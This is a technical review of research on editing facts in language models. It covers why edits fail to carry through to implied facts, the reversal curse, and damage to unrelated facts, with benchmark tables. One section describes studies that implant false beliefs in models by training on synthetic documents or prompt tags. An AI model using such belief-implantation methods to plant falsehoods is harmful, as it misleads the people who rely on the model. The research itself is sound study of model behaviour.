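The main dataset has 9,218 such cases, all with false edits. A second has 1,868 cases built from real changes between the Wikidata of April 2021 and that of April 2023, such as Rishi Sunak's arrival as British prime minister. Zhong and colleagues ran their experiments with false edits on 3,000 of the cases. For GPT-J, editing one case at a time, the percentages were:

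| Method | Edited facts recalled | Cases with every single fact recalled | Chain questions right | Chain questions right, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After editing with MEMIT, GPT-J could recall every fact in the chain in 91 per cent of cases but answered the chain question correctly in only 7 per cent. The fair baseline is the unedited model's accuracy of 40.5 per cent, because that model could recall every fact but usually failed to combine them. The edits therefore reduced accuracy on chain questions by more than four fifths.

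The last column of the table gives scores for prompts that got the model to write out the intermediate facts before answering. This hardly changed the unedited model's score but nearly tripled ROME's. Writing the steps splits one long question into several short ones, which an edited model can often answer. Still, ROME's 19.9 per cent was only half the unedited model's score.

The number of edits in a case also matters. *Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* reports that only 1,093 of the 3,000 cases involve a single edit, while 840 involve three or four.

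The same breakdown in *Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2024) has 1,000 chains of two facts, 1,000 of three and 1,000 of four. A model can therefore fail a case because one of several edits did not work, which is a different fault from failing to reason with an edit that did.

Zhong and colleagues also proposed MeLLo, a method that does not change the model's weights. It keeps the edits in a separate list, has the model split the question into smaller ones, and checks each tentative answer against the list for an edit that contradicts it. With MeLLo, GPT-J got 38.9 per cent of the chain questions right, almost exactly its score before any edit. When the list held the edits for all 3,000 cases at once, its score fell to 14.2 per cent. The score of GPT-3.5, a stronger model, fell from 52.1 to 30.9 per cent.

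In September 2024 Zhong and colleagues corrected the set of 3,000 cases because some of them conflicted. If one case changes a fact that another relies on, and a researcher makes both edits in the same model, the recorded answer to the second case may no longer be right. This should matter little when each case gets a fresh model, as in the table, but scores for thousands of simultaneous edits from before the correction are not safely comparable with later ones. A model can also reach the right final answer through wrong steps, so *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced a stricter score that counts an answer as correct only if every intermediate answer is correct too.

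Questions that take more steps are not always harder for an edited model. With popular subjects in RippleEdits, ROME on GPT-J scored 44 and 21 per cent on the two kinds of composition, which take two steps, but 5.5 per cent on logical generalization, which often takes only one. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) nevertheless concludes from both benchmarks that performance falls as the number of steps grows, and describes two-step questions as the weakest point in RippleEdits.

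### Results from 2025 and 2026

The scores so far come mostly from older models, GPT-J (2021) and the original LLaMA (2023). Newer editing methods have not solved the problem, at least on the models tested. Park and colleagues tested MEMIT, AlphaEdit and their own method, SUIT, on 100 edits from the popular subset. AlphaEdit answered 21 per cent of the logical generalization questions correctly and SUIT 26 per cent. On Compositionality I, AlphaEdit scored 48 per cent and SUIT 50 per cent. All three methods scored zero on Compositionality II. SUIT has a large advantage on CounterFact in leaving other people's facts unchanged, but it had no similarly large advantage in propagating edits.

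Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, turned to a different kind of model. A masked diffusion model does not write from left to right. It starts with an answer made up entirely of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in whatever order it is most confident about. MEMIT worked poorly on such models when the new answer was longer than one token, because it had searched for a value that worked with every blank still empty. Park and Jo's correction also includes partly filled answers in the search. They tried 100 popular edits on two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and on two ordinary ones of similar size, with these percentages:

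| Model and method | Edits that took | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 44 | 19 | 45 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5, MEMIT | 99 | 6 | 39 | 41 |
| LLaDA, MEMIT | 18 | 33 | 67 | 65 |
| LLaDA, corrected MEMIT | 58 | 14 | 83 | 73 |
| Dream, MEMIT | 20 | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Dream, corrected MEMIT | 70 | 22 | 70 | 51 |

The correction may not have harmed logical generalization, although scores on both diffusion models were less than half as high with it. The scores cover only successful edits, and the corrected method succeeded with many more of them, including harder ones. When Park and Jo looked only at facts that both versions had edited successfully, logical generalization was the same with and without the correction, at 33 per cent for LLaDA and 50 per cent for Dream. Those comparisons rest on nine and eight edits, so they can't rule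 out a real difference.

The same problem affects every comparison between RippleEdits scores computed over different sets of successful edits. A method that succeeds only on the easiest edits can score higher on propagation than one that succeeds on nearly all of them. This table therefore gives little reason to conclude that Llama 3 propagates edits better than Qwen2.5, or to compare either with the 2023 figures.

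Results for the same method also vary widely between studies. MEMIT scored 100 per cent on aliases in Park and Jo's tests and 13 per cent in those of Park and colleagues, though each used 100 popular edits. In Cao and colleagues' tests with 120 popular edits, ROME reached the alias in 53 per cent of cases on GPT-2 XL and 73 per cent on Llama 2 7B, whereas Cohen and colleagues had reported 100 per cent on GPT-2 XL. In-context editing clearly did best in 2023 but later came close to the bottom, with IKE scoring at most 9 per cent on Compositionality I and 5 per cent on aliases. The prompt format may account for much of the gap, since IKE puts sixteen worked examples before the new fact and the earlier study used one plain sentence, but the models also differed. The original study is therefore not enough to conclude that in-context editing propagates well in general.

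Cao and colleagues had more success on Compositionality II with MEGA, a method that adjusts the model's activations as it runs instead of its weights. It scored 45 per cent on GPT-2 XL and 25 on Llama 2, compared with 0 and 4 for ROME. But for these tests they trained the adjustment partly on ten prompts per edit that stated logical implications of the new fact, so the model may have been taught some of the consequences instead of deriving them.

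None of these studies tested a current frontier model. For RippleEdits, the largest model to have its weights edited is still GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, and the largest to receive an in-context edit is GPT-3. The newer tests used models with at most 13 billion weights. For MQuAKE, *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) ran MeLLo and PokeMQA on the much larger DeepSeek-V3, but both methods leave the weights unchanged. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still used the much smaller GPT-J.

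This is partly because outsiders can't rewrite the weights of a closed model, and editing a large open one takes a lot of computing power. A frontier model would very probably reason better from a corrected fact in its prompt than LLaMA did in 2023. It is an open question whether it would also make better use of a fact edited into its weights.

### Which consequences are correct?

All these scores depend on knowing what should follow from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody knows this. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, so the difficulties of that problem apply to editing too.

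If a model is edited so that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it isn't clear what probability it should then give to Obama being American. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but in many cases it isn't clear which world that is. Simple edits have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there is little reason to prefer any one of the many other possible homes.

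An editing method also typically gets only a prompt and a new ending, without the context a person would want. Someone who heard that the Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so and what they meant. What a rational agent should conclude also depends on its prior beliefs, so two models with different background beliefs could respond differently to the same edit without either being wrong.

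The RippleEdits paper, for example, is inconsistent about whether Prince's mother should change when an edit makes Carminowe his brother. In the paper's illustration of relation specificity, she must stay the same. But its description of how questions are generated lists the mother among the relations that depend on the sibling, with the rule that siblings have the same mother. Under that rule, Carminowe's mother should replace Prince's original mother. The data need not contain this contradiction, because the generator leaves dependent relations out of the relation specificity questions.

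Neither verdict is clearly right, because the edit is consistent with three families. Prince could have Carminowe's mother, Carminowe could have Prince's, or they could be half-brothers with different mothers. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 questions by hand for grammar and for whether the subject and object were the right kinds of thing. That check would catch a question about the capital of Hillary Clinton, but not an expected answer that doesn't follow from the edit.

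On 100 logical generalization questions after in-context edits, GPT-3 was evasive 49 per cent of the time and LLaMA 28 per cent, which could explain why GPT-3, the larger model, scored lower. The scoring counts "unknown" as a mistake, but it might be the most sensible answer for someone asked to imagine that Prince had a different brother and then to name his mother.

The expected answers in tests of composition can also depend on what is assumed to stay fixed. In one MQuAKE case, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is then which city the employer of the film's creator has its headquarters in. The expected answer is Beijing, because Watt worked for the university, but this follows only if everything else about Watt stays the same. If he had created *WALL-E*, he would more plausibly have worked for Pixar in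 Emeryville, which is the old answer and counts as wrong.

The objection doesn't apply to aliases, though. If Prince has a brother called Carminowe, then so does Prince Roger Nelson, because they are the same person. It also doesn't apply to strict entailments, such as the fact that siblings are siblings of each other. The objection barely applies to Compositionality II. Having another brother gives no reason to doubt that Prince founded Paisley Park Records, and if he did, the founder's siblings include Carminowe. Yet edited models often get these questions wrong. ROME on LLaMA scored 16 per cent on Compositionality II with popular subjects, and SUIT and AlphaEdit scored zero. The low alias scores that Cao and colleagues found can't be a matter of interpretation either.

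Edits that state true facts also avoid most of the difficulty, because the actual facts determine what follows from them. ROME did no better on these edits. On the recent facts in RippleEdits, GPT-J answered 30 per cent of the Compositionality I questions correctly after a ROME edit. On the real changes in MQuAKE, the edited model recalled every edited fact but answered only 0.3 per cent of the chain questions correctly, down from 34.3 per cent before editing.

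Hase and colleagues offer another answer to their own objection. They generated noisy sentences from Wikidata facts, trained a language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the exact probability that a rational agent should assign to each related fact after an edit, so the right answer is not in dispute. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these. The training data described a much simpler world than the one a large model learns about, but edits still failed to propagate to related facts.

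Logical generalization is therefore the least trustworthy score, because it mixes strict rules, such as the rule that siblinghood is mutual, with loose ones, such as the rule about mothers. If a model fails half of those questions, some of its answers may have been wrongly marked as errors. An error is much harder to defend when a model gives Prince a brother but answers that Prince Roger Nelson doesn't have that brother, since both names refer to the same person.

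## Why models do not draw the consequences of an edit

Edited models get even undisputed consequences wrong partly because of how language models store and combine facts. Unedited models make similar mistakes, and editing methods add further problems.

### Facts stored in one direction

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked who her son was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79 per cent of the time. When they asked for the child of each parent it had named, it answered correctly for only 33 per cent, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. Training that discourages GPT-4 from revealing information about people may explain some of the failures, but Llama 1 models without such training showed a similar gap.

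Berglund and colleagues did not know what text GPT-4 had learned from, so they ran a more controlled test with invented celebrities. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts, each worded 30 ways, in sentences that put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Afterwards GPT-3 could name the person from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, GPT-3 never named the person correctly from the description, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra facts in both orders did not help. Yet models can easily reverse a fact that is in their prompt.

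One tentative explanation is that training on "A is B" only improves the prediction of B from A. This training may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but it does not reward adding information about A to the representation of B.

Locate-then-edit methods are one-sided in the same way. When ROME makes Nora Velde an employee of the Zurich bank, it changes the value that her name's key returns. A question about who works for the bank starts from the bank's name, which has a different key and so probably triggers little of the edit. Likewise, giving Prince a brother called Carminowe changes what the model retrieves for Prince, but a question about Carminowe's siblings starts from Carminowe's name. This would explain some of the low scores on logical generalization.

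Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested nine editing methods on five models. In one example, they edited a model to make Paris the capital of England, then tested the reverse by asking for England's capital. They asked open questions only about relations whose reverse has a single right answer, which leaves less room for dispute about what should follow from an edit. After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B recalled 98.45 per cent of the new facts in the edited direction but 0.88 per cent in reverse. Most methods did not even make the right reverse answer more probable. The in-context method IKE reached 51.78 per cent in reverse.

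*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that even in a model that can fill in either end of a sentence, an edit fitted to one key may not change the answer to the reverse question. Its remedy, Multi-View Edit, builds keys from both sides of the statement.

Several changes to training weaken the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 per cent on a task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once in normal order and once reversed with the names kept intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks.

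*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more surprising remedy, which is to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about who is related to whom, yet with them a model with a billion weights answered up to half the reverse questions, up from almost none. Ma, Huang and colleagues also proved why this can work in a simplified model with one layer. Training tends towards the simplest weights that fit the data, by a particular measure of simplicity. Once the data include the identity sentences, those weights also contain the reverse links.

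A model that can recall a fact in both directions may still store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models that had overcome the reversal curse by learning to fill in hidden words. When training never hid a fact's first entity for the model to predict, reverse accuracy fell to zero. The internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other fact. This suggests that the model stores two entries, although the classifier could detect only linear patterns and would have missed a nonlinear link. If there are two entries, an edit to one could leave the other unchanged.

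The gap between forward and reverse recall is smaller in newer models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the text that came before it. GPT-5 could recall 82.9 per cent of its stored facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. Letting it reason before answering cut the gap from nine percentage points to two.

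When Calderon and colleagues offered multiple-choice answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. They conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. But a multiple-choice question supplies the missing name, so a model could check each option in the forward direction. A model that reasons before answering could come up with candidates and check them the same way. The results therefore do not show whether the model stored the reverse link.

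### A second step that comes too late

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced these two steps in six models with 6.9 to 70 billion weights. They inserted the vector from the last token of "Imagine" into another prompt to get the model to describe what the vector represented. The description named the intermediate person or thing in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the full question correctly.

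A model identifies the intermediate entity before it finds the final answer. When LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the intermediate entity first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the final answer appeared around layer 17, at the last token of the sentence. Each token passes through the layers only once, so a model that identifies Lennon too late has only the later layers left to find his wife, and those layers may not contain that fact.

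To test this idea, Biran and colleagues collected questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both steps separately. In four of the six models, the intermediate entity appeared at a later layer, on average, for these questions than for those the model got right. The researchers then copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, at the same token, and let the model continue, so that the early layers could process it again and supply the missing fact. In 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, at least one combination of layers produced the right answer.

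In that figure, a question counts as repaired if any combination worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 combinations. Any single combination would probably repair fewer questions. Biran and colleagues say that this method, which they call back-patching, isn't a practical way to answer questions. But it shows that the models often had the necessary fact and failed to use it in time.

An edit can make this timing problem worse. MEMIT, for example, writes new facts into layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. When a question mentions Prince by name, his name passes through those layers and triggers the edit. When the question mentions only the founder of Paisley Park Records, the model must first identify him as Prince, which may not happen until after the edited layers. Hochman and colleagues found that models can often recall a fact through deeper layers as well, but editing the early layers might leave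 the old fact in the deeper ones. Biran and colleagues didn't test edited models, so this is only a plausible explanation for the zero scores on Compositionality II.

It would also explain why writing out the steps nearly tripled ROME's score on MQuAKE. Once the model has written "Prince", that name passes through every layer, starting with the first. An in-context edit has a similar advantage, because later layers can still attend to the new fact in the prompt.

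### Implied facts stored as separate entries

If a model worked out Velde's city from her employer, changing the employer would change the city too. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) tested whether a model does this when it can. The study trained small models with 31 million weights entirely on synthetic facts. These facts consist of arbitrary numbers, but the paper illustrates them with a story in which Mary works at Acme Corp, Acme is in Springfield and Mary lives in Springfield.

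In the basic version, every subject had six independent facts, each with 400 possible answers, and the model could learn about 120,000 subjects with 95 per cent accuracy. In a second version, each answer had a fact of its own (Acme, for example, has a location), and the training text also stated what this fact implied about the subject. The model could then learn only about 80,000 subjects, with 97 per cent accuracy. With 120,000 subjects and five times as much training, accuracy reached only 85 per cent for the original facts and 88 per cent for the implied ones.

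A model that derived Mary's city from her employer would have to learn only one extra table, listing each employer's city. Iofinova and Alistarh estimate this extra information at about 41,000 bits, compared with roughly 21 million for the facts in the basic version. Adding so little information should not reduce the number of subjects the model can learn by a third.

Choosing among 400 answers takes 8.6 bits, and choosing among the 40 possible implied answers takes 5.3, so storing both separately would take about 62 per cent more space per subject. That would leave room for about 74,000 subjects, which is close to the actual number. This calculation is rough, partly because the two versions did not reach the same accuracy.

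Iofinova and Alistarh could change a subject's original fact by fine-tuning or with ROME, but the implied fact changed practically 0 per cent of the time. When two facts about a subject always had matching values, however, changing one with ROME also changed the other in 90 per cent of cases. The model had apparently linked facts that always matched, but not facts connected through a third fact.

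In the basic version, the models were tiny and were trained on each fact 460 times, which may favour memorising facts over deriving them. Large models learn from much more varied text, but that text also states many implied facts outright, so large models too could learn them without deriving them.

### Edits that follow gradients instead of logic

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for something that predicts whether an edit will spread from one fact to another. Their measure, GradSim, is

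GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here x is the fact to edit, y is a related fact, q is a question about one of these facts, and a is the answer to that question before the edit. The gradient ∇P measures how much the probability of that answer would change with a small change to each of the model's weights. A cosine near 1 means the same weight changes would raise both probabilities, while a cosine near 0 means changes that affect one answer have little effect on the other.

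For a very small fine-tuning step, a link between the two facts follows from calculus. If the step has size η and goes in the direction of the first gradient, the second probability changes by approximately

η ∇P(aₓ | qₓ) · ∇P(a_y | q_y)

So facts with similar gradients change together, whether or not one follows from the other. This needn't be true for a large change or for a method such as ROME, which doesn't simply follow the gradient.

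The formula also connects gradients to keys. For a single token, the gradient for an MLP's second matrix is the product of the key and a vector that represents the change needed in the value. The cosine between two such gradients is the cosine between their keys multiplied by the cosine between their value changes. A question that starts from a different name can therefore have a gradient with low similarity to that of the edited fact, even if the question and the fact are logically equivalent.

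Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, mostly with the popular subjects in RippleEdits. GradSim correlated with how well an edit spread to facts that should change, with a coefficient of up to 0.85 (1 is a perfect linear relationship). It showed no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same. The results fell into two clusters, which they think represent successful and failed edits, and the difference between these clusters may explain part of the correlation.

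They then looked at cases where similarity and logic conflict. In their running example, an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- **Negation.** For "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the edited models also answer "Syria". The original and negated statements have very similar gradients, so raising the probability of "Syria" for one raises it for the other.
- **Over-rippling.** Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the model may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The gradient for "Syria" as an answer to this question is much closer to that of the edited fact than the gradient for "Arabic" is.
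- **Other languages.** Qin and colleagues edited Baichuan, a model for Chinese and English, in one language and questioned it in the other. It did poorly, and the gradients had almost nothing in common.

According to the paper's abstract, such failures often occur with very low similarity. This holds for the failure across languages, but negation fails because high similarity spreads the edit to a sentence where it doesn't belong.

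All of this evidence is correlational, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. They did not alter the similarity between two facts' gradients and check whether the edit's spread changed. Similar gradients might cause an edit to spread, or something else might cause both the similarity and the spread, such as how often the two facts appeared together in the training text.

### Methods that make edits spread

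One way to make an edit spread is to train the model on many texts that take the new fact for granted. In their study of implanted beliefs, Slocum and colleagues began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim was true, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. A language model then planned, wrote and revised news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the trained model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

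Training on paraphrases of the description led to less propagation than training on many kinds of text. After training on varied documents, a false claim about the law of gravity even affected the model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

Part of this success may come from documents that state a fact in both directions or spell out its implications. But that can't explain the whole difference from AlphaEdit, because Slocum and colleagues also split the description into single claims and inserted those with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit often inserted one aspect or consequence without producing a coherent set of beliefs.

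A carefully written prompt also made the model use a false claim in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it. Most beliefs implanted by training on documents withstood such arguments. Still, this training did not always produce a consistent belief. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text.

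Training a model separately for every correction is slow. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained a single model, based on Qwen3 8B, to accept whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt. The training documents covered thousands of false facts, and each document followed a tag containing the fact it covered. They then tested the model with facts that were not in the training documents.

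An answer counted only if it acted on the fact without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. When the original model used the fact, it nearly always named the source, so its low score does not show that it usually ignored the fact.

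The trained model also did almost as well as separately trained models on many questions about indirect consequences, although it gave in more easily when challenged. Separate training weakened the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, while the single model largely kept that ability. But like any in-context edit, the single model's corrections work only while the fact is in the prompt.

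Another approach is to make the model write down the intermediate steps. *RIPPLECOT* puts five worked examples before the question, each consisting of a new fact, a question that depends on it, a line of reasoning and an answer. The table compares this with other methods on GPT-J and Vicuna 7B, a chat model. It gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly:

| Method | GPT-J, MQuAKE | GPT-J, RippleEdits | Vicuna, MQuAKE | Vicuna, RippleEdits |
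|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 18.1 | 48.4 | 12.2 | 68.7 |
| MEMIT | 12.3 | 50.2 | 9.0 | 59.3 |
| New fact in the prompt | 67.2 | 26.1 | 20.6 | 82.0 |
| "Think step by step" | 59.3 | 30.2 | 20.0 | 43.2 |
| RippleCoT | 81.7 | 47.5 | 87.3 | 89.8 |

RippleCoT's gains on MQuAKE are large, but its worked examples also come from MQuAKE, and it puts those most similar to the question first, so they may help the model more than they would elsewhere. On RippleEdits with GPT-J, RippleCoT did slightly worse than MEMIT. Simply telling the model to think step by step did not reliably help, and it nearly halved Vicuna's score on RippleEdits compared with just stating the new fact. The baselines also need some caution, because the paper gives two different scores for MeLLo with GPT-J on MQuAKE, 41.2 and 20.3 per cent.

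### The same edit in different models

Slocum and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the method, whereas Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, kept the method the same and changed the model. They trained 27 small models from scratch on 1,000 invented families, each with ten members. For half the families, the training text left out who the mothers and fathers were, but a model could work this out from the sons, daughters, husbands and wives. Every model learned its training text perfectly. Some could also name nearly all the missing parents, while others mostly could not. The successful models had all been trained with a stronger penalty on large weights, although the penalty didn't guarantee success.

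The successful models represented family relations in a particular way. For each relation r, Kim and colleagues looked for a matrix M such that

sᵀMo

is close to 1 when person o has that relation to person s, and close to 0 otherwise. Here s and o are the vectors for the two names. This form, called bilinear, works in both directions because sᵀMo equals oᵀMᵀs. Turning the matrix for "husband" on its side gives one for "wife". Multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gives one for "father", since a father in these families is always the mother's husband. In a model that had escaped the reversal curse, matrices of this kind identified the right relative more than 95 per cent of the time in some middle layers, compared with a third by chance. In a model that had not, they did little better than chance.

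Kim and colleagues then edited the models to give some of the women new husbands, fine-tuning one layer at a time. The edit itself worked almost perfectly in both kinds of model. In models with the bilinear structure, it usually also made the woman the new husband's wife and made him the father of her children, but in the others it almost never did. Across the models, the accuracy of the bilinear matrices accounted for about 94 per cent of the variation in how well edits spread.

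The test depends on a rule that holds only in its artificial world, where a woman's new husband becomes the father of her existing children. It is also unknown whether large models trained on ordinary text have the same structure. Still, the experiment shows that the way a model represents facts can determine whether an edit spreads, even when the editing method stays the same.

When a model does not draw the consequences of an edit, the cause is partly the editing method and partly the model. If a consequence does not follow from a ROME edit, that alone is weak evidence that the model stores the edited fact and its consequence separately, because training on varied documents might have made the consequence follow.

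## Facts that should stay the same and are disturbed

When an edit moves Nora Velde from the shipping firm to the bank, her birthplace should remain Ghent and her old colleagues should keep their jobs. Current methods often change both kinds of fact, and which error is worse depends on the method and the model.

### The person's other facts

Zhang and colleagues built FINE-KED, a set of 3,085 edits, to measure damage close to the edit. Each edit comes with a question about another fact that has the same subject and should not change. One edit makes Muhammad al-Jawad, a ninth-century imam, the father of the American politician Mitch McConnell. The model's answer that McConnell is a US citizen should stay the same. An answer counts as correct only if it is the model's top prediction, which is stricter than CounterFact's comparison of two probabilities.

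The questions fall into three levels, based on a language model's rating of how similar their relations are to the edited ones. The easy examples are about people's children and awards, the middle ones are about places of birth and death, and the hard ones are about countries, such as a question about a country's capital after an edit to its head of state. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B. Its last column comes from a separate test on 1,000 CounterFact records and covers other subjects that share the edited subject's old object.

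| Method | Easy | Middle | Hard | All same-subject facts | Other subjects (CounterFact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 81.1 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 85.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.4 | 63.0 | 49.6 | 62.8 | 7.0 |
| MEND | 71.5 | 63.4 | 54.7 | 65.2 | 36.0 |
| ROME | 56.8 | 50.7 | 47.8 | 53.0 | 77.3 |
| MEMIT | 64.6 | 54.9 | 62.6 | 61.5 | 80.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 68.1 | 59.2 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 78.5 |
| DiKE | 72.7 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 70.6 | 82.8 |

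After a single ROME edit, the model lost about a third of its correct answers about the same subject. It lost about a fifth after an AlphaEdit edit and about an eighth after an edit with DiKE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose. With AlphaEdit and DiKE, the losses were larger for places of birth and death than for the other levels. GPT-J lost even more. Its share of correct answers fell from 87.6 per cent to 50.3 after ROME, 57.2 after AlphaEdit and 71.3 after DiKE.

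Some errors have no visible connection to the edit. An edit that named CNN as the journalist Sanjay Gupta's employer should have left his religion as Hinduism, but the model answered Roman Catholic (with ROME) or Judaism (with AlphaEdit). In other cases, the model gives the new object as the answer to a different question. One careless edit gave Eldar Zeynalov's place of burial as "United States Assistant Attorney General", and after ROME the model gave the same phrase as his citizenship.

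A few of these losses may be reasonable consequences of the edit rather than disturbance. One edit moves the birth of the Ghanaian footballer Christian Atsu to Klara Church Parish, in Stockholm, but the expected answer for his citizenship is still Ghana. Someone who learned that Atsu was born in Sweden might reasonably doubt that answer. Hase and colleagues raised this difficulty about propagation. It makes the line between wanted and unwanted ripples less sharp than the scores suggest, though it doesn't explain the answers about Gupta's religion.

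### Splitting the subject representation

ROME's loss does not protect a subject's other facts. Zhang and colleagues added this protection by requiring each edit's new value to preserve three of those facts, such as McConnell's wife and birthplace. ROME's score on Llama 3 rose from 53.0 to 62.3 per cent, and MEMIT's from 61.5 to 66.3. The McConnell example tested his citizenship, which was not one of the three, so protecting a few facts seems to help preserve others too. But someone has to look up the protected facts for every edit.

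DiKE instead learns, once, how to divide a subject representation into a part that concerns the edited relation and a part that doesn't. If s is the subject representation and r is the vector at the end of the prompt, which reflects the relation, the two parts are

t = f(M₁s + M₂r)

u = f(M₃s + M₄r)

where t is the part to edit, u is the part to leave alone and f is a simple non-linear step. Two more matrices put the parts back together, so that s ≈ M₅t + M₆u.

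Training adjusts all six matrices toward several goals. The two parts should differ from each other, but each should resemble s, and together they should reproduce it. The model should still be able to answer the question about the relation to be edited when t replaces the subject representation, and questions about the subject's other facts when u replaces it. The training data contained 4,722 facts about 1,784 subjects, few of whom appear in FINE-KED.

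To make an edit, DiKE changes only t until the model gives the new answer, and recombines the parts into a new target for the subject representation. It then computes MEMIT's change to the weights for this target, Δ, and replaces it with

Δ′ = (M₃ᵀM₃ + I)⁻¹Δ

where I is the identity matrix. M₃ is the matrix through which u depends on the subject representation, so the formula shrinks the update in the directions that matter to u. If M₃ stretches one of its principal directions by a factor σ, the update in that direction shrinks to 1/(1 + σ²) of its size. It stays whole when σ is 0, and falls to a half when σ is 1 and a tenth when σ is 3.

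A gap of ten points remains partly because the component of the update that affects u never reaches zero. The formula also ignores the non-linear step f, and the learned split only approximates whatever division the model uses. DiKE still writes through the key at the last token of the name, so any damage from the update reaches every question about Velde. The experiments do not show how much each of these contributes.

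The split carries over to new cases. DiKE scored between 70 and 73 per cent at every level on questions where neither the subject nor the relation had appeared in its training data, while ROME scored between 46 and 57. Llama 3 probably arranges at least some facts in similar ways for different people, because a split learned from other people should not work this well if each person's facts were arranged differently.

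### Other people's facts

With every locate-then-edit method in the table, scores fell less for facts about other subjects than for other facts about the edited subject. ROME lowered the CounterFact neighbourhood score, which covers other subjects, from 85.9 to 77.3 per cent, and the score for other facts about the edited subject from 80.9 to 53.0 per cent. The two falls are not directly comparable because the questions and the scoring differ.

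Zhang and colleagues directly compared the subject's own facts with facts about other subjects over 1,000 edits, and the subject's own facts also fared worse. This comparison has a different weakness, because the facts about other subjects, such as Bill Gates founding Microsoft, had a different relation and object as well. It therefore shows that Velde's birthplace is at more risk than an unrelated fact like the founder of Microsoft, but not that it is at more risk than her colleague's employer.

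Fine-tuning reverses the order. It preserved more of the subject's own facts than ROME did, but the score for the neighbours' facts fell to 7 per cent. This fits the way the two methods work, since ROME's change is triggered by the subject's name, while fine-tuning's is also triggered by words such as "works for". The same model can therefore appear to link one person's facts to each other or different people's employers to each other, depending on the editing method.

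The usual scores may also miss damage. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) argues that existing tests of specificity are poorly suited to models that answer freely, and proposes measuring how far the edited model's behaviour departs from the original's. General tests are even less sensitive. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), edits to Llama 3 8B hardly affected accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the largest decline, from ROME, was 1.17 per cent. Questions written to detect such damage showed clearer differences between the methods. An edit could therefore seriously damage a model's facts about one person while barely lowering its score on a general test.

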